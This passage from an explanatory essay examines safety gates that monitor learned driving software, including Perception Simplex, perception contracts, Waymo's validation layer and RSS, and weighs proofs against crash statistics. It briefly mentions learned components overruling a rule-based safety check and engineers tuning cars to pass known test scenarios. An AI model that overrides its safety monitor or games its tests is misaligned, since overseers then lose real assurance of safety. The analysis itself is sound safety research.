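Jackson and colleagues had also considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception, but concluded that this wouldn't work. Perception Simplex does it by limiting the monitor's task to detecting whether something solid is in the way, which doesn't require identifying the object.

Its detector compares lidar points from neighbouring beams, starting with a point on the ground. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it labels the point as an obstacle. This is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to prove how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. They had analysed the same detector earlier, in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). If the main software misses an obstacle that the detector finds in the car's path, the car brakes. The proof guarantees that it avoids stationary obstacles as long as its speed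 stays below

v = √((bρ)² + 2bD) − bρ

where b is its braking, ρ its response time and D the distance within which detection is certain, less a safety margin. In their simulation, b is 7.5 m/s² and ρ is 0.01 seconds. For an obstacle 75 centimetres high, roughly the back of a saloon car, the limit is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This implies that D is only about 21 metres. With braking of 4 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the limit would drop to about 43 km/h, which is fine for most city streets but useless on a motorway. A lidar with more beams would raise it.

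They also tried the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. They counted the other ten as detected but split into several pieces, which left no misses. Even if all 7,565 were independent, this would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. The argument for the detector therefore rests mainly on the proof. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, and it assumes that every beam returns from the first solid thing it hits. Fog, smoke and very dark or transparent surfaces can break that assumption, but engineers can test for these much more easily than for everything that might confuse a neural network.

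The guarantee also doesn't cover vehicles that move into the car's path, and once the main software detects the obstacle too, the gate stops intervening, even if the car is about to hit it. Other rules, such as the following-distance rule, would have to cover those cases. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a complementary monitor that uses lidar and each object's earlier motion to catch large errors in its listed distance or speed.

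### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group keeps the learned perception and calculates how wrong it can be before the car becomes unsafe. Quanta Magazine compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can obey the speed limit by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit.

The formal version starts with a set R of safe states in which the controller can keep the car for ever if perception is perfect. A perception contract M lists, for each true state x, the estimates that the perception software might produce. It has to meet two conditions:

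- *Conformance*: in every environment the contract covers, the software's actual estimate is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in R.

The 10% distance margin is a simple contract of this kind. Calculating the larger gap establishes correctness, but someone still has to show that the sensor is accurate to within 10%.

A car on the road doesn't know its true state, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse. Their software works out which true states could have produced the estimate and makes the controller respond to the riskiest one. For example, if the measured gap is 77 metres and may be off by up to 10% of the true gap, the car behaves as if the gap were 70 metres. They prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds.

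The tests used simulated cars that kept their lane and followed another car, with RSS for emergency braking. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, one clear and five deliberately bad. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With two ordinary neural networks for perception, all nine clear-weather runs were safe, but all 45 in bad weather ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and lengthened those 33 by only 2.8% on average.

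The proof contributed much less to safety than this suggests. In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set of possible states, so the theorem didn't apply. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten estimates a second, the true state would fall outside the set almost once a second, although most of these misses would be harmless. Miao and colleagues learned the set from three hours of simulated driving, so more data would probably help, but they acknowledge that any method based on data has this problem.

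The group also acknowledged this in earlier work. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) says that real perception software is unlikely to conform perfectly, and estimates conformance from samples. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), Sun, Yang and Mitra learned a set that contains the true value with high probability, and used it to land a small drone safely where a controller without it failed. Both results depend on whether the samples resemble the conditions the machine will meet, which is Dietterich's problem again. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who works with Mitra, told Quanta Magazine that most errors happen when people act on things they wrongly think they know.

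Repeated observations make a missed object much less likely only if the detector's errors are largely independent. If a detector misses an object 10% of the time and each look is independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. But if the detector misses the object because its training data contained nothing similar, it tends to miss it on later looks too. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which derives high-probability safety bounds that allow for failed detections, identifies this correlation between errors as the key technical concern. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes keeping formal safety methods effective under noisy and delayed perception as a core difficulty for the field.

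### Networks without an object list

End-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a trajectory, make the gate's task harder because they may never produce an object list. Without one, the gate receives a path and a speed but has no gap to compare with the safe distance. Guan and colleagues report that public papers on such networks mostly offer better benchmark scores instead of formal guarantees. They expect practical systems to need something that constrains or monitors the network while it drives, and say engineers can add this without giving up end-to-end learning.

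One solution is to train the network to output a list of objects and road features alongside its trajectory, as Waymo does. The gate can then apply its usual rules and block a trajectory that runs into a listed pedestrian. But if the list and the trajectory come from the same internal representation, they will often share mistakes. A network that confuses a white lorry with the sky would probably leave it off the list and also plan a path through it, and the gate would approve that path. This means c in the voting argument could be very large. The list and the trajectory can also disagree, as when the network steers around something it never listed.

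Another approach, used in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), applies rules directly to the network's internal numbers in systems that work without explicit object positions. One example rule is that a robot holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. This approach can catch many failures, but only if the network represents safe and unsafe situations differently, which Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee.

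The gate can also have its own perception. Certified control could work with an end-to-end network, even though Jackson and colleagues assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design and contrast this with end-to-end learning. A separate program, instead of the network, could prepare the lidar certificate by selecting points along the proposed path, and the monitor would check them as before. A detector like the one in Perception Simplex could also test the path against every obstacle it finds, without comparing lists of obstacles.

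Separate perception is probably the best choice for someone who wants a proof, because it works with any network and the proof stays valid when engineers retrain that network. It also makes the gate stricter. If the detector mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle, the gate has to brake even when the network correctly recognises it as harmless, because nobody has proved that the network is right.

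## Judging gated cars by their driving record

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas. A learned driver plans each taxi's trajectory, which separate software in the car can block. The taxis are therefore the best-documented trial so far of something like a gate on public roads, although Waymo has disclosed little about how the blocking software works.

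### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* outlined the system. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini models, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even though the lane is clear. Both networks feed a third part, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then checks these trajectories.

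The parts of Waymo's system exchange learned numbers that people can't read directly, but they also produce an explicit list of objects and road features. Waymo says this list is partly for validation during driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) added that the layer checks every trajectory against traffic laws and "hard physics-based constraints", and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said such a layer is needed because pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale, and even the best AI models hallucinate.

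Waymo doesn't mention a formal proof in either account, nor does it specify the constraints, what the car does after a rejection or how often rejections happen. It published both accounts voluntarily to win trust. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, linked the first account to recent incidents in which pets had died, though a spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press.

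An AI-based layer could still contain a provable gate if a short program checked the physical limits, a learned program looked for other risks, and either could veto a trajectory. Engineers could prove the short program sound without analyzing the learned one, because an extra veto only removes actions from G, the set of actions that the gate allows. They would also need a fallback proved safe for when no trajectory passes. But if the learned program can overrule the short one, as the scoring formula overruled RSS in *AutoAgent0*, the proof no longer covers what the car does.

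In the December account, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer Waymo calls independent relies heavily on those signals, it may share the driver's perception errors.

### Mobileye, NVIDIA, Wayve and Tesla

Mobileye says RSS is the basis of the driving policy in its automated cars. Outsiders can examine these rules, and computer-checked proofs exist for the simplest of them, but outsiders can't check whether Mobileye's software applies the rules correctly.

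Mobileye doesn't rely on proof alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, discuss the usual statistical benchmark of whether a car goes longer between failures than an average human driver. They and three colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, according to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*. They also want the car to take no unreasonable risks, and they want its maker to disclose which risks it considers unreasonable. Ruling out unreasonable risks addresses failures that may not show up in an average. A fleet could have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers and still occasionally drive at full speed into a parked fire engine in broad daylight.

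They also doubt that more data will fix such failures. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they argue that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to such systems, but Dietterich's worry about unfamiliar objects lends it some support.

Mobileye has much less evidence from road driving than Waymo. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) reported that its system accounted for more than 60% of valid permits in Germany for testing Level 4 vehicles, but the number of permits doesn't show how often these vehicles crash. Level 4 vehicles drive without human supervision under specified conditions.

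NVIDIA supplies technology to other companies. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes a classical safety stack that runs in parallel with the end-to-end one. An NVIDIA diagram shows the end-to-end model beside a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails send either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" to the controls, which is essentially the Simplex architecture.

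These descriptions don't specify what the guardrails check or whether they use the Safety Force Field, for which NVIDIA published a proof in 2019. As evidence of safety, NVIDIA offers certified development processes, tests in simulation and a laboratory that inspects how its customers integrate the parts. None of this is a crash record or a proof about the complete car.

Axios names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. That description doesn't show whether a separate program checks the network's proposed actions. Without such a check, the case for safety would have to rest on the network's performance in tests and on the road.

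Tesla's record is also hard to interpret. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* describes the company as trying to turn Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, into full autonomy, an approach that Waymo calls a "false summit". When a person supervises the network and can take over, that person does the gate's job, so the crash record measures the network and the person together.

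### The argument that testing would take 30 billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could drive enough miles to establish safety statistically. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A human driver has a fatal accident with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Society will probably want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means 10⁻⁹ per hour. They compare this to the probability that an aircraft's wing spontaneously comes off in flight.
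3. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. The probability that they see no fatal accident is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is at least e⁻², or about 14%. They therefore can't reliably tell this car from one that never crashes.
4. Testing for 10⁻⁹ thus takes more than 10⁹ hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles.
5. If engineers change a single line of the planning software, the testing has to start again, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

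The arithmetic, if anything, understates how much testing is needed. For small p, the probability in the third step is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. Bringing it below 5% takes three times as much driving, so the testers would need 90 billion miles without a fatality. A fleet driving five million miles a week would take 115 years to cover even 30 billion.

The first step overstates how dangerous human drivers are. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover puts the US rate at one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore be about 280 times better than human driving, rather than a thousand times. The 30-billion-mile figure doesn't change, but it depends heavily on the second step. Jackson and colleagues' method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is safer than human drivers, and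 2.75 billion to show that it is ten times safer.

Companies could try to make up the distance in simulation, and Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driver. Suppose a simulator predicts one driver's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then install a new driver that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, confuses people by doing something odd and causes a crash. The old driver never did this, so the simulator may have predicted its accident rate without modeling how people react to such behavior. Waymo's simulated traffic responds to its car, which makes the tests much more informative, but somebody still has to show that the simulated people respond as real ones would.

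They make similar objections to two other kinds of evidence. Test drivers intervene more often than cars crash, but a company can reduce interventions by testing on easy roads, and near misses may not predict the rare, difficult crashes. When a car is judged on a known list of test scenarios, engineers may tune it to pass them.

### What Waymo's mileage establishes

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The following figures cover all 271.3 million miles:

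| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

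The reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. There were only three serious crashes, but a standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, and nine crashes would still be about 85% below the human figure.

These are Waymo's own numbers, but the basic result has also been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. They estimated a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types they studied was significantly more common than among human drivers.

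The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Until June 2025, federal rules required self-driving companies to report tiny scrapes that human drivers would ignore. So for *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They discarded duplicates, crashes on private property and other irrelevant records, which left 736 crashes. Of those, 22% seemed reportable, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

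The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash and use different benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and people crash more often.

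Insurance claims come closer to testing a guarantee that the car never *causes* a crash, because they depend on who is liable. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models.

Still, all these comparisons are with drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The record therefore doesn't show that the cars avoid every crash a careful driver would avoid. In 2026, US investigators opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

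The record is also too short to establish a fatality rate. Waymo has presumably passed 275 million miles since June, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. It has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but those crashes came from human mistakes, and a network may make different ones.

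If a type of failure has never occurred in 271.3 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once in 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If these cars did all of that driving, a failure at that rate would occur about 35,000 times a year. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a bad software update could affect the whole fleet on the same day.

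Waymo pools its results across all software releases, so the objection that each release should restart the count applies, though much less to injuries than to deaths. If a release drove 40 million miles before being replaced, human drivers would have about 151 injury crashes over the same distance. A release that matched Waymo's average so far would have 27, so analysts could easily confirm the improvement from that release alone. But human driving at the US average would cause less than half a death over that distance, so analysts would learn almost nothing about the release's fatality rate even if it had no fatal crashes.

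By then, however, the release has already driven on public roads. A proof about a gate is available before the first trip.

### What regulators accept

Regulators mostly review how a company manages safety and what happens when its cars are on the road. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system under EU Regulation 2022/1426. Mobileye (2026) describes a year-long review of its processes, policies and division of responsibility for developing, testing and deploying the cars. A company could pass such an audit with or without a proved gate. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping is closer to a gate's rule because it sets minimum following distances, but it doesn't require a mathematical proof that the software keeps them.

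US federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS notes that other companies don't, which makes it impossible to calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, but that can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. IIHS president David Harkey thinks the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

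Waymo also writes safety cases. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines one as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its car is safe enough to drive without a person. It describes the system, how the company developed it, the measures used to validate it and the test results. The aim is to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", a much looser standard than mathematical proof. A proof about a gate could be one of many pieces of evidence in a safety case.

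Shladover wants regulators to approve safety cases before companies deploy their cars. He also argues that driving software can't depend entirely on machine learning and needs "explicit algorithmic safety guardrails", so he sides with the people who want gates. Yet the evidence he asks for is quantitative results from supervised tests on real roads.

None of these rules requires a proof, and it isn't obvious that they should. A regulator that required one would have to approve the guarantee and every assumption behind it, and the IEEE 2846 standard lists assumptions but leaves most of their values unspecified. A company could also meet the requirement with a theorem that is irrelevant to its cars because of their perception errors. But a regulator could reasonably ask companies to state what their gate guarantees, if anything, and to report how often the gate's assumptions fail on the road.

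### Two readings of Waymo's record

A defender of gates could argue that Waymo is a counterexample to the first half of the dilemma. Its software can veto any trajectory, and its cars still carry passengers through San Francisco. If these vetoes often made the cars brake for no good reason, we would expect other drivers to hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, and that they ran into other vehicles 91% less often.

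This is good evidence that a gate need not make a car drive badly. It doesn't show how much driving the layer prevents, because crash rates don't measure long waits, detours or requests to remote staff. Waymo's comparisons also exclude freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, so they don't cover the merges that are hardest for a provable gate.

A critic would reply that the dilemma concerns gates simple enough to prove safe, and that Waymo's layer illustrates its second half, that a useful gate is too complex to prove safe. Waymo wanted cars that could drive well, so it built an AI-based layer and tested it instead of proving it safe. This reading better fits what Waymo has published, because the defenders need one gate that is both useful and proven safe, and Waymo's has no known proof.

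The lack of a published proof from Waymo doesn't show that a provable gate would have failed. No regulator asked Waymo for a proof, and the company may have seen little reason to produce one. It may also have proved parts of its safety layer without publishing the results.

People outside Waymo also can't tell how much the layer contributes to safety. If the learned driver almost never proposes anything dangerous, the record is mostly due to the driver. If the layer blocks something dangerous every thousand miles, the cars depend on it heavily, and it matters much more whether anyone has proved it sound. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the layer intervenes and how many of those interventions were necessary, as Pek and Althoff did for their 17 km route.

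A fleet that used RSS as an unconditional veto and published both its mileage and its rejections would test the dilemma more directly. Mobileye seems closest to being able to run one.
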